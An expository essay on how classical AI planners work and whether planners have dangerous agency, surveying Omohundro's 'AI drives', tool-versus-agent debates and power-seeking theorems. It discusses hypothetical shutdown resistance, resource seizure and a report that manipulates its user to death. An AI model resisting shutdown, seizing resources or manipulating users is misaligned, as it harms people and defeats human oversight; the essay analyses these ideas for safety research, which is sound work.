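# Why classical AI planners are not dangerous agents, and whether learned planners are like them

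## What does a classical planner compute?

A classical planner is a computer program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. People write a description by hand of which facts matter, what each available action does to those facts, which of them hold at the start and which must hold at the end. The planner does the rest by search. Researchers have applied classical planners to freight transport, lift control, manufacturing, a NASA deep-space mission and the game of bridge.

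Classical planning began with Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Shakey had to get from place to place and push objects to particular spots, and its programmers needed software to work out the order of the moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described their solution before they had finished building it. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published the design under the same title, and planners still use a simplified form of its notation.

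The 1970 note distinguishes routines from operators. A *routine* is the subprogram that makes the robot roll or push. An *operator* describes, in the planner's notation, what the routine should bring about. During planning, STRIPS applied operators to descriptions of the room, and nothing in the room moved. The robot ran the matching routines only afterwards. A planner outputs a list of steps that somebody or something else has to carry out.

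Since 1998, most researchers have described planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues introduced it in *PDDL* (1998) so that planners could compete on the same problems. They meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning what can happen and what effects follow, and deliberately left out advice on how to reach a goal.

### States, actions and plans

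Suppose a road links three places in a line, A–B–C. A truck is at A, and two packages at B have to get to C.

A *state* is the set of all facts true at one moment. A *fluent* is a fact that actions can make true or false. The delivery problem has eleven fluents: the truck can be at A, B or C, and each of the two packages can be at A, B or C, or in the truck. The layout of the road is also a fact, but it isn't a fluent because no action changes it.

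An *action* in STRIPS notation has three parts. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it. Its add list contains the facts it makes true, and its delete list contains the facts it makes false.

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | truck at A; road from A to B | truck at B | truck at A |
| Load package 1 at B | truck at B; package 1 at B | package 1 in truck | package 1 at B |
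| Unload package 1 at C | truck at C; package 1 in truck | package 1 at C | package 1 in truck |

To apply an action *a* in a state *s*, the planner checks that every precondition is in *s*, takes out the delete list and puts in the add list:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Driving from A to B therefore turns {truck at A, package 1 at B, package 2 at B} into {truck at B, package 1 at B, package 2 at B}. The programmer does not write a separate entry for every stretch of road. One general entry with variables is enough, and in PDDL it looks like this:

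```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?x ?y - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (road ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?y) (not (at ?t ?x))))
```

The word "not" in the last line serves as the delete list. The planner replaces the variables with the objects in the problem, which is called grounding. For the delivery problem, this gives sixteen concrete actions: four drives, six loads and six unloads. The facts and the action entries together make up the *domain model*, the planner's whole description of what exists and what each action does to it.

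A *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end, here "package 1 at C" and "package 2 at C". The goal does not mention the truck, so it may finish anywhere. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each one is applicable when its turn comes and after which every goal fact is true. The shortest plan for the delivery has six steps:

1. Drive from A to B.
2. Load package 1.
3. Load package 2.
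4. Drive from B to C.
5. Unload package 1.
6. Unload package 2.

No plan with fewer than six actions works. Each of the two packages must be loaded and unloaded, which takes four actions, and the truck must drive to B and then to C, which takes two more.

The truck has 3 possible positions and each package has 4, so there are 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 states, and in three of them both packages are at C. A person could draw the whole map on a sheet of paper. With 10 trucks, 50 places and 100 packages, each truck can be in any of 50 places and each package can be in any of 50 places or 10 trucks, which gives 50¹⁰ × 60¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁹⁵. The action entries stay the same length, but the number of concrete actions grows, though far more slowly than the number of states. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, calculate that 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations give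 45 million possible "load" actions alone.

### Searching with an estimate

The simplest method is forward search. The program starts from the initial state, generates every state it can reach with one action, and repeats this from each new state until it finds one that satisfies the goal. This works for 48 states. For 10¹⁹⁵ states, the program needs a way to tell which ones are promising, so planners use a *heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining distance from a state to the goal.

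*Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) describes HSP, a planner that derives a heuristic automatically from the action descriptions in any domain, so a programmer doesn't have to write one for trucks, another for lifts, and so on. HSP derives the heuristic by solving an easier version of the problem, called the *delete relaxation*, in which every delete list is empty. In this version, a fact that becomes true stays true, so a truck that drives from A to B is then at both A and B.

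In the delivery problem, the first round of actions adds "truck at B". The second adds "truck at C" and puts both packages in the truck. The third makes it true that both packages are at C. (It also makes it true that both are at A, since "truck at A" is never removed.) *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes FF, which beat every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition. FF works backwards through these rounds to pick out a relaxed plan. Two unloads at C require two loads and a drive from B to C, and those require a drive from A to B. That makes six actions, so the estimate is six, which happens to be exactly right.

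HSP's own method was cruder. It estimated the number of actions needed for each goal fact separately and added the results. Getting the truck to B takes 1 action and getting it to C takes 2. Getting a package into the truck takes 2, and getting it to C takes 5, which is 1 to unload it plus the 2 for the truck and the 2 for loading. The estimate for two packages is therefore 10, which counts the drive from A to B four times. This is too high, but Bonet and Geffner found it useful in practice, since a search mostly needs a way to tell which of two states is nearer the goal.

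In the initial state, the only applicable action is driving to B. Once the truck is at B, there are four applicable actions. FF's method gives an estimate of 6 for driving back to A, 5 for driving on to C with an empty truck, and 4 for loading either package. A search that follows the lowest estimate loads a package, after which the estimates fall to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

One of those numbers is too low. An empty truck at C is six actions from the goal, because it has to go back to B, pick up both packages and return. The relaxed plan has only five, because a truck that has been at C still counts as being there after it leaves, so it doesn't need to drive back. If the program finds the *shortest* relaxed plan, its estimate can be too low but never too high. Any plan that works in the real problem also works when nothing gets deleted, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the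 shortest real one.

### Good plans, best plans and the difficulty of finding either

Whether a lower bound matters depends on the kind of plan the user wants. *Satisficing* planning accepts any plan that reaches the goal. A satisficing planner might carry the first package to C, go back for the second and return. This plan is valid and takes eight steps. *Optimal* planning requires a plan of least cost, which here takes six steps.

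The standard algorithm for finding an optimal plan is A\*, which always continues from the state with the smallest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to go. It guarantees an optimal plan if the heuristic that supplies the estimate is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates. A planner can also trade quality for speed by multiplying the estimate by a weight. Bonet and Geffner used a weight of 5 in HSP2, the successor to HSP. With a larger weight, the planner usually reaches a goal sooner but finds a longer plan. If the heuristic is admissible, that plan costs at most the weight times the optimum.

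Optimal plans are hard to compute. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) ran Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, on 900 tasks from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Scorpion solved 221, and their own planner solved 281. Their planner uses heuristics tailored to each domain, each with a computer-checked proof of admissibility. The heuristic for lifts is similar to the counting argument above. It counts two actions for every waiting passenger, one for every passenger aboard, and one for every floor that the lift still has to visit. With packages in place of passengers, it gives 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6 for the delivery problem.

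Satisficing planners solve a larger share of tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the same competition. Scorpion Maidu, a satisficing relative of Scorpion, solved 234 of them, slightly fewer than the best language model tested. The tasks differ, so the comparison with 221 out of 900 is only rough. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically needed only seconds for the tasks they solved.

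Classical planners have also improved a lot. For *Planner Museum* (2026), Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues got 29 planners from past competitions running on modern machines and gave them all the same problems. The best of the 1998 planners solved 42, FF from 2000 solved 537, and Levitron from 2023 solved 953. Every planner ran on the same hardware, so the gain comes from better algorithms and code.

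The difficulty of planning in general limits what better algorithms can do. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

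The first half of the proof shows that planning needs only modest memory, even though the shortest plan may be exponentially long. To find out whether 64 steps can lead from one state to another, a program can try every state as a halfway point and check whether 32 steps suffice for each half, then split again. It has to store only one halfway point for each level of splitting. The second half shows that planning can be as hard as any problem in the class. Bylander turned each step that a computer with limited memory might take into an action, so that finding a plan amounts to running the computer. The result still holds when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

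Planning is easier when actions cannot delete facts. If actions have no delete lists and no precondition requires a fact to be false, facts only accumulate, and no plan needs more steps than there are facts. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists then takes polynomial time, although finding the *shortest* plan remains NP-complete, which in practice means intractable for large cases. FF uses this gap in the delete relaxation by quickly finding a relaxed plan that is reasonably short but not necessarily the shortest.

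Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case, so planning can be intractable in general even though planners solve some large problems in seconds. Delivery problems are far from the worst case. If roads connect all the places, a dispatcher can deliver 100 packages one at a time, without searching the 10¹⁹⁵ states. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that almost all the benchmark domains of the time had a similarly easy procedure for finding a plan, as long as it didn't have to be the best one.

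### What the description leaves out

The initial state of the delivery problem lists three fluents: truck at A, package 1 at B, package 2 at B. The description doesn't need to include that the truck is *not* at C, or that no road runs directly from A to C, because under the *closed-world assumption* anything not stated as true is false. Ghallab and colleagues made this the default in PDDL, and a domain has to explicitly declare any exception. The set of objects is closed in a similar way. The planner builds its facts and actions from the objects in the file, so if the file contains one truck, no plan can use a second.

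The programmer lists the facts that each action adds and deletes, and the planner treats every other fact as unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this rule to get around the frame problem. An earlier system by Green needed a separate axiom for each thing that an action left unchanged, for example that a box stays put when the robot moves. After each move, the program might then have to prove again that the box was still in its place.

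Both rules save a lot of effort, but they apply only to the file and don't constrain what happens in the real world. A real truck burns fuel and wears its tyres, and it may block somebody's gate while the driver loads. These are *side effects*, changes that a plan makes in the world that are not part of its goal. They cannot count for or against a plan unless someone has written fluents for them.

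Aiello and Georgievski list the further assumptions that define classical planning. The initial state is complete and fully observable, every action has exactly one outcome, and only the actions in the plan change the state. In the delivery problem, this means the truck never breaks down and no thief takes a package from B. The planner therefore doesn't need to check whether the plan worked as expected, and it has no way to detect that it didn't.

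In scheduling, as described in *Bridging the gap between planning and scheduling* (Smith, Frank and Jónsson, 2000), there is little choice about which actions to perform, and the difficulty lies in ordering many more of them than planning involves. Classical planning assumes that only the planner's own actions change the state. Game-tree search, the method of classic chess programs, drops this assumption, so the program has to look for a move that works against the opponent's replies.

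### Means, ends and danger

*Dangerous agency* is both the disposition and the ability to gain resources or resist correction in the real world in pursuit of a goal. A bulldozer can do a lot of damage but doesn't have dangerous agency, because it pursues no goal. Neither does a program that only rearranges facts in its own memory, because it gains no resources outside that memory, however extensively it searches.

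A classical planner only finds means to ends. In the delivery problem, "truck at B" is not part of the goal, and it enters the plan only because loading the packages requires it. A condition pursued only because it helps to reach the final goal is an *instrumental subgoal*, and a planner generates thousands of them. This makes classical planners look like ideal candidates for dangerous agents, according to a common argument that competent planning leads almost automatically to dangerous agency. The argument is that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any goal, so a program that is good enough at finding means to ends should sooner or later find those.

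Yet nobody fears these programs, although people have run them for more than half a century on problems far larger than any human could plan by hand. No one expects a logistics planner to acquire a second truck by fraud or to stop its operators from switching it off. Either the search for means to ends is not what makes an agent dangerous, or something else about classical planners prevents the danger. Several features of the delivery problem could do so: the list of facts is closed, only sixteen actions are permitted, the search can fail on hard instances, and the model includes neither the computer nor the person who typed in the goal.

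## In what sense does a planner or a chess program have a goal?

The delivery planner's "goal" is only a list of two facts to check states against. A person with a goal does much more. For example, a dispatcher who has promised to get two packages to C will phone another haulier if the truck breaks down, and will object if the boss sells the truck. The argument that competent planners are dangerous depends on a program's goal working like the dispatcher's. The best-known example used in that argument is a chess program.

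### The chess robot and the plug

The example comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. These drives lead systems to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own software and prevent changes to their goals. In a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless it was designed very carefully, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

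Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. He made similar arguments about resources, copies and self-improvement, and said that the logic applies to almost any simple goal.

The conditional is hard to dispute, but it applies only to a robot that meets four conditions. Its goal must be about chess games in the real world, including future ones. Its model must include the possibility that someone switches it off. At least one of its actions must affect whether that happens, and it must choose actions by their predicted results. The delivery planner meets only the last condition. None of its eleven fluents describes the computer, and none of its sixteen actions operates a power switch. Its six-step plan is just as good if the computer is switched off after printing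 it. An ordinary chess program also meets only the last condition, because it searches for moves that win the game on the board and doesn't represent its own power supply.

Omohundro himself showed in the lecture that a chess robot's behavior depends heavily on what its goal refers to. Suppose the robot counts its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can simply increase the number and never play, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games. Two robots with equal chess skill would therefore behave very differently. The period a goal covers also matters. Unplugging the robot after the present game doesn't interfere with a goal of winning that game, but it does interfere with a goal of winning as many games as possible.

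### A goal inside a search space

The unsigned essay *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) rejected the chess example altogether. It appeared on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University led by the philosopher Jan Broersen.

The essay makes two objections. The first is that a chess program has no goals, only its designers do. The essay relies little on this objection and grants that it can be useful to describe what a program does in terms of goals. Its main objection is that designers define a goal relative to a search space, which for a chess program is the game of chess, and that the goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power lets the program search more of the game, but cannot lead it to a strategy that isn't part of the game. The essay applies this argument to neural networks and evolutionary methods as well as to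 hand-written rules.

This describes the delivery planner. A faster computer would find the six-step plan sooner, but it would still not find a plan that involves bribing the owner of a second truck. The essay also considers a chess program whose search space includes actions outside chess, and concedes that such a program could well find the strategies that Omohundro describes. Its example is a military drone that can identify and kill people. If someone taught the drone chess, it would not be surprising if it killed its opponent.

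With that concession, the two sides agree that a program that searches only chess moves will ignore the plug, and that one that searches a wide range of real-world actions for ways to win may not. They disagree about how the first kind of program could become the second. The essay assumes that designers would have to widen the search space. Omohundro expected learning and self-improvement to widen it, and argued that a powerful system would treat any barrier around its own code as a problem to solve. But a program can only solve problems that its model contains. If a planner's model doesn't include the planner's code, a barrier around that code can't appear in the model as an obstacle to getting packages to C.

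### "Trying to win"

The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* bases its argument on how chess programs behave. Once trained, a program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't register that successive positions belong to the same game, doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, and doesn't look for more games to win. Saying that the program is "trying to win" describes its choice of legal moves very well but predicts almost nothing else about it.

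The post mainly argues that a program's chess play can't show whether its goal extends beyond the board. One scoring rule might give a point for a win by any means, including cutting the opponent's power, while another gives a point only for a win by legal moves. Both rules pick the same move in every position, so no amount of chess can show which one a program follows. Many such rules fit the same play, and only a few amount to "trying to win" in the real world. The post adds that training works against those few, because any computation a program uses on the world outside the board is unavailable for finding good moves.

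The first half of this argument is less reassuring than it seems, because if we cannot tell from chess games which rule a program follows, we also cannot tell that the rule is harmless. This is not a concern for a program that receives only board positions and outputs only moves. For a trained system with a wider range of inputs and outputs, the case for harmlessness depends on the claim about wasted computation.

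The post criticised a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, for using chess programs as examples of systems with goals. A MIRI staff member replied in the comments that chess systems do pursue goals and are safe because they have very few possible outputs. A developer can list all the outputs in advance and check whether any is dangerous. A chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations, not counting the choice of piece when a pawn is promoted. Nobody can check every output of a general system in every setting.

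The delivery planner has only sixteen actions, but it outputs sequences of them. There are 16⁶, or about 17 million, possible sequences of six actions, although few are valid plans. With 10 trucks, 50 places and 100 packages, there are 100,000 load and unload actions alone, and nobody could check all the plans that combine them. Checking each action separately is feasible, but it misses harm from combinations, such as ten trucks arriving in one narrow street. A small set of actions therefore explains the safety of chess programs better than it explains the safety of large logistics planners.

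The post's author replied that the number of outputs was the wrong criterion and the narrowness of training mattered more. On this view, a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without acquiring any preference for chess, even though it can output any text.

### Planning without acting

Even a planner with a broad goal might be safe if it only made suggestions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), where he criticized the institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky also pointed out that Omohundro had defined AI as a system that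 has goals and acts in the world, which assumes the point in dispute.

He had already sketched such a tool for general problems in an exchange of emails with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
score = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    keep the action whose outcome has the highest score
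report(best_action)
```

An agent would have "execute" in the last line instead of "report". The data and the list of possible actions are fixed, so the program gains nothing by collecting more. STRIPS separated planning from acting in the same way.

Tallinn objected that the division is easy to remove, because someone could write a short master program that repeatedly queries the tool for the next action and carries it out. His example was a loop that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was probably trivial. He thought the tool would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but he expected the danger to come from the user rather than the program. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described doing much the same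 thing in everyday work, first writing a script that answers a question, then giving it the power to act once its answers are reliable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, concentrated on the program itself. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) lists four components of the sketch that he called "magical", meaning that nobody has specified how they work. One works out what the user wants, one predicts the consequences of actions, one finds a good plan without trying every possibility, and one explains the plan to the user.

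In a classical planner such as the delivery planner, people supply the goal and the domain model, a heuristic guides the search, and anyone can read the six steps of the plan. Karnofsky's description of a tool therefore fits it well. Yudkowsky's objection applies to a tool for general problems, where a program would have to supply the goal and the domain model.

Yudkowsky expected particular trouble with having a program explain its plan. A chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but its reason is a tree of billions of positions. If the designers score the report as well as the plan, the report itself becomes a means to an end. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and near. The user commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

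Yudkowsky also denied that most software only makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples weaken Karnofsky's generalisation, but nobody fears that these programs will take power, so carrying out actions instead of suggesting them isn't enough to make a program dangerous.

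### Planning as a service

The example of the fatal report depends on what exactly the program maximises. There are two possibilities:

- advice: choose the plan *a* with the highest value of U(result if somebody carries out *a*)
- persuasion: choose the report *r* with the highest value of U(result if somebody reads *r*)

In both formulas, U measures how good a result is. Only the second rewards a program for frightening or flattering its user, because the first assumes that somebody carries out the plan. K. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, relied on this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that optimising results conditional on actions does not entail optimising to manipulate the client's decisions, but added that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

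His larger proposal is that highly capable AI can consist of many services for bounded tasks instead of one agent with a goal of its own. He devoted a section to design and planning because they look like the hardest case, and he granted that an AI design system matches the classic template for a dangerous agent. He answered that high-level design breaks down into distinct subtasks that are not themselves agent-like, and that human oversight improves the result instead of merely slowing it down. In a haulage firm, for example, one program could propose routes, another could estimate their cost, and a manager could choose between them.

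Classical planners show that such a planning service is possible when people write the model, but not that it would stay bounded at the superhuman level Drexler had in mind. He acknowledged that the services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study. Tallinn's master program would work with a collection of services just as it would with a single tool.

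### Six traits of agency

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) offers a way to describe these systems without first settling whether they have goals. It separates the objective people design a system for from any goal the system itself has, and lists six traits that make up goal-directed agency, each a matter of degree. Ngo thought that a calculator probably has none of these traits, and that a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent. The table applies his definitions to the delivery planner and to an ordinary chess engine.

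| Trait | Delivery planner | Chess engine |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None. The model has a truck and packages but no computer. | None. The model has both sides' moves but no machine that chooses them. |
| Planning: considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | High, within the listed actions | High, within the legal moves |
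| Consequentialism: chooses by the value of outcomes | High. It tests final states against the goal. | High. It rates the positions that moves lead to. |
| Scale: takes account of effects far away and far in the future | Low. Nothing exists beyond A, B and C, or after delivery. | Low. Nothing exists beyond the board, or after the game. |
| Coherence: works as a whole towards one plan | High | High |
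| Flexibility: adapts the plan when circumstances change | Low. It outputs a fixed list, and someone has to run it again. | High during the game, since it searches again after each reply. None outside it. |

A planner and a chess program both score high on planning, consequentialism and coherence, the traits that come with search. They score lowest on self-awareness and scale. Ngo thought that instrumental subgoals such as gaining resources lead to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from them, so the low score on scale matters a good deal.

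The planner's low scores on self-awareness and scale come from its domain model. Its search code is the same for trucks, lifts and anything else someone can describe in PDDL, so a user could raise the score for scale by writing a larger PDDL file, without changing the planner.

### Disputes about words and disputes about behaviour

Whether a chess engine "has a goal" depends mostly on what we mean by "goal". The MIRI staff member says it has one and the post says it doesn't, but both expect the engine to choose winning moves and do nothing about being unplugged. In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one reader granted that Google Maps has a goal, which is to arrange the pixels on the screen to show the shortest route. That goal covers nothing beyond the pixels, which is roughly what Karnofsky meant by saying that Google Maps has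 no goal. As Ngo noted, practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that a system maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

The words "tool" and "agent" are similarly unclear. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* first suggests that an agent has its own goals, while somebody else sets a tool's goals. It then asks how the two would differ inside a machine if a programmer had given both the same goal. For the delivery planner, the useful question is whether anything carries out the plan without a person checking it first.

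Other disagreements are about what systems would do. *Chess bots do not have goals* predicts that training in a narrow domain will not produce a wish to win outside it. Ngo thought learned goals would probably extend to larger scales, just as human ambitions have outgrown the conditions in which people evolved. This dispute doesn't affect the delivery planner, because it wasn't trained. Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree about whether a planner that can solve general problems would give advice without manipulating the reader.

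Omohundro and the Utrecht essay make different predictions about how a program comes to have options that involve its own plug. The essay is right that, for a classical planner, somebody has to write those options in. The search code would not prevent a programmer from adding a fluent for "computer is on" and an action that guards the switch.

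## Would a planner seize resources if its model allowed it?

A planner would seize a resource if doing so made its plan shorter or lowered its cost. An optimal planner compares plans only by their cost, so naming an action "steal truck" rather than "load package" does not affect its choice. A plan can include stealing a truck only if the people who wrote the domain model included such an action.

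### Subgoals that every plan needs

Classical planners already look for instrumental subgoals, and some do so systematically. LAMA, which won the satisficing track of the 2008 International Planning Competition, is named after *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a given problem. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) gives the example of a box that has to reach another city. Trucks drive only within a city, so every plan must bring the box to the airport and then put it on a plane, although neither step is part of the goal.

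LAMA finds most landmarks by working backwards from the goal. For each landmark, it collects the actions that could make that fact true for the first time. Any precondition that all these actions share is also a landmark. In the delivery problem, only unloading at C can produce "package 1 at C", and this requires "truck at C" and "package 1 in truck". The package stays at B until the truck picks it up, so it must first be loaded there, which makes "truck at B" a landmark too.

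At the start, six landmarks remain: the truck at B and at C, each package in the truck, and each package at C. LAMA estimates the distance to the goal by counting the remaining landmarks, and it also uses a variant of FF's estimate. Here the count is six, which is also the length of the shortest plan. When Richter and Westphal added landmarks to a version of LAMA without them, its score on the 270 competition tasks rose from 201 to 227. The score rewards both solving a task and finding a plan with a low total action cost.

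Some subgoals are useful for many different goals, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. It clearly holds in the small model of the delivery problem, where a user could pick any of 48 states as the goal. For 47 of them, the truck has to go to B at some point, to pick up a package or to get to C. The only exception is the initial state, which needs no plan. The convergence is harmless here because the shared subgoal is only to have the truck at B.

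### A barrier on the road

Now suppose a barrier blocks the road between B and C. A truck can pass if somebody removes the barrier or if the driver has a permit. The programmer adds four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove barrier | truck at B; barrier in place | road clear | barrier in place |
| Request form | none | form in hand | none |
| File form | form in hand | form filed | form in hand |
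| Collect permit | form filed | permit held | form filed |

The drive from B to C now has two versions, one that requires "road clear" and one that requires "permit held". The second column below shows the result of a search for the shortest plan. The third shows the result of the same search if the programmer deletes the "remove barrier" entry.

| Step | Removal in the model | Removal not in the model |
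|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from A to B | Request form |
| 2 | Load package 1 | File form |
| 3 | Load package 2 | Collect permit |
| 4 | **Remove barrier** | Drive from A to B |
| 5 | Drive from B to C | Load package 1 |
| 6 | Unload package 1 | Load package 2 |
| 7 | Unload package 2 | Drive from B to C |
| 8 | | Unload package 1 |
| 9 | | Unload package 2 |

The six original steps are still necessary, and getting past the barrier takes at least one more, so every plan has at least seven. All twelve plans with exactly seven steps remove the barrier, and they differ only in the order of loading, unloading and removing it. A satisficing planner might return the permit plan instead. LAMA keeps looking for shorter plans after it finds one, so it could start with the permit plan and later replace it with one that removes the barrier.

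Without the removal entry, the planner cannot produce a plan that removes the barrier, however long it searches. "Barrier in place" is true at the start, and no action's delete list now includes it, so it stays true after any sequence of actions. "Permit held" also becomes a landmark, because there is now no other way to reach C.

The same reasoning applies to taking somebody else's property. In the example of the road without a barrier, suppose the firm's truck starts one stop further away, so that it needs two drives to reach B. A neighbour's truck is parked at B, and the model contains an action for taking it. Using the firm's own truck takes seven steps and taking the neighbour's takes six, so a search for the shortest plan returns the theft. A programmer could forbid the theft, or the removal of the barrier, but would first have to think of it.

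### What domain models leave out

As Richter and Westphal define it, a planning task consists of the usual facts, actions, initial state and goal, plus a cost for each action. Nothing in it describes the program that does the planning. The competition tasks of 2008 came from nine domains, including lifts, freight transport, woodworking and the puzzle game Sokoban. A typical freight model leaves out most of what a power-seeking agent would need:

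| Not in the model | Plans that therefore cannot come up |
|---|---|
| The computer that runs the planner | Adding processors, copying the program to another machine |
| The people who use the planner | Deceiving or obstructing them |
| An off switch | Guarding or disabling it |
| Money that a plan can earn or spend | Buying a truck, paying a bribe |
| Persuasion | Talking a haulier into lending a truck |

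If the model has no fluent for the computer, the same state describes a world where the computer is running and one where someone has switched it off. The planner cannot rank one world above the other, so keeping the computer on cannot improve a plan.

Even adding the fluent "computer on" and an action "guard the switch" would not be enough to make the planner protect the computer. In classical planning, only the listed actions change the state, so nobody in the model switches the computer off. In the original delivery problem, guarding the switch would add a useless seventh step.

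The programmer would also have to make unloading require "computer on", perhaps because the computer controls a crane at C, and make some step in the plan lead to a shutdown. Suppose a supervisor switches off the computer when the truck arrives at C, unless somebody has guarded the switch. The programmer can write this as two versions of the drive from B to C, one that requires a guarded switch and one that requires an unguarded switch and deletes "computer on". The shortest plan then has seven steps, including guarding the switch.

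This planner would output a plan to resist being switched off for the same reason that it outputs a plan to drive to B. But it has no special concern for itself, because nothing in the program identifies "computer on" with the machine it runs on. If the fluent were "forklift on" instead, the planner would output the same kind of plan to keep the forklift on.

### Theorems about resources and power

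Several researchers have tried to prove that capable agents will tend to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Their results depend on similar assumptions about what the agent's world contains.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. Its model universe has a finite number of separate regions. An agent can act in each region and use resources from one to make further actions possible in another. It chooses the strategy that leads to the final state with the highest total utility. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility.

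Their main theorem gives two conditions under which every optimal strategy for such an agent extracts resources from a region the agent is indifferent to. The agent must be able to extract resources there without permanently using up others, and those resources must allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them. The same is true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

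Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about, and there is one region it doesn't care about. If the regions it cares about contain at least as many 0s as the neglected region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the neglected region's bits. They compare the neglected region to the part of the universe where humans live.

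Like this agent, an optimal classical planner has a finite list of actions, knows exactly what each one does and finds the best plan. But it can completely satisfy its goal. If utility is 1 when both packages are at C and 0 otherwise, and the firm's own truck is enough to deliver them, extra resources cannot raise the utility above 1. The theorem then doesn't imply that the planner must take anything. In the earlier example, the planner chose the neighbour's truck only because this saved a step. If the firm had no truck of its own, every successful plan would have to include taking one.

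Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that exact maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment and that their agent is separate from the universe in which it acts. They can represent its death only by adding a rule that certain states take away all its useful actions, which is much like writing "computer on" into the delivery problem by hand.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, obtained a different kind of result. They used *Markov decision processes*, models in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities and each state carries a reward. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across many possible reward functions:

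POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random numbers.

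A simple example shows why most reward functions favour staying on. An agent can go left into a state called "off", which it can never leave, or right, where it can settle in either of two other states. Suppose the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal in the other four. If there were 1,000 states to settle in on the right, "off" would be best in only one in 1,001 of the possible orders.

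Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result. In their Pac-Man example, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids immediate death, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

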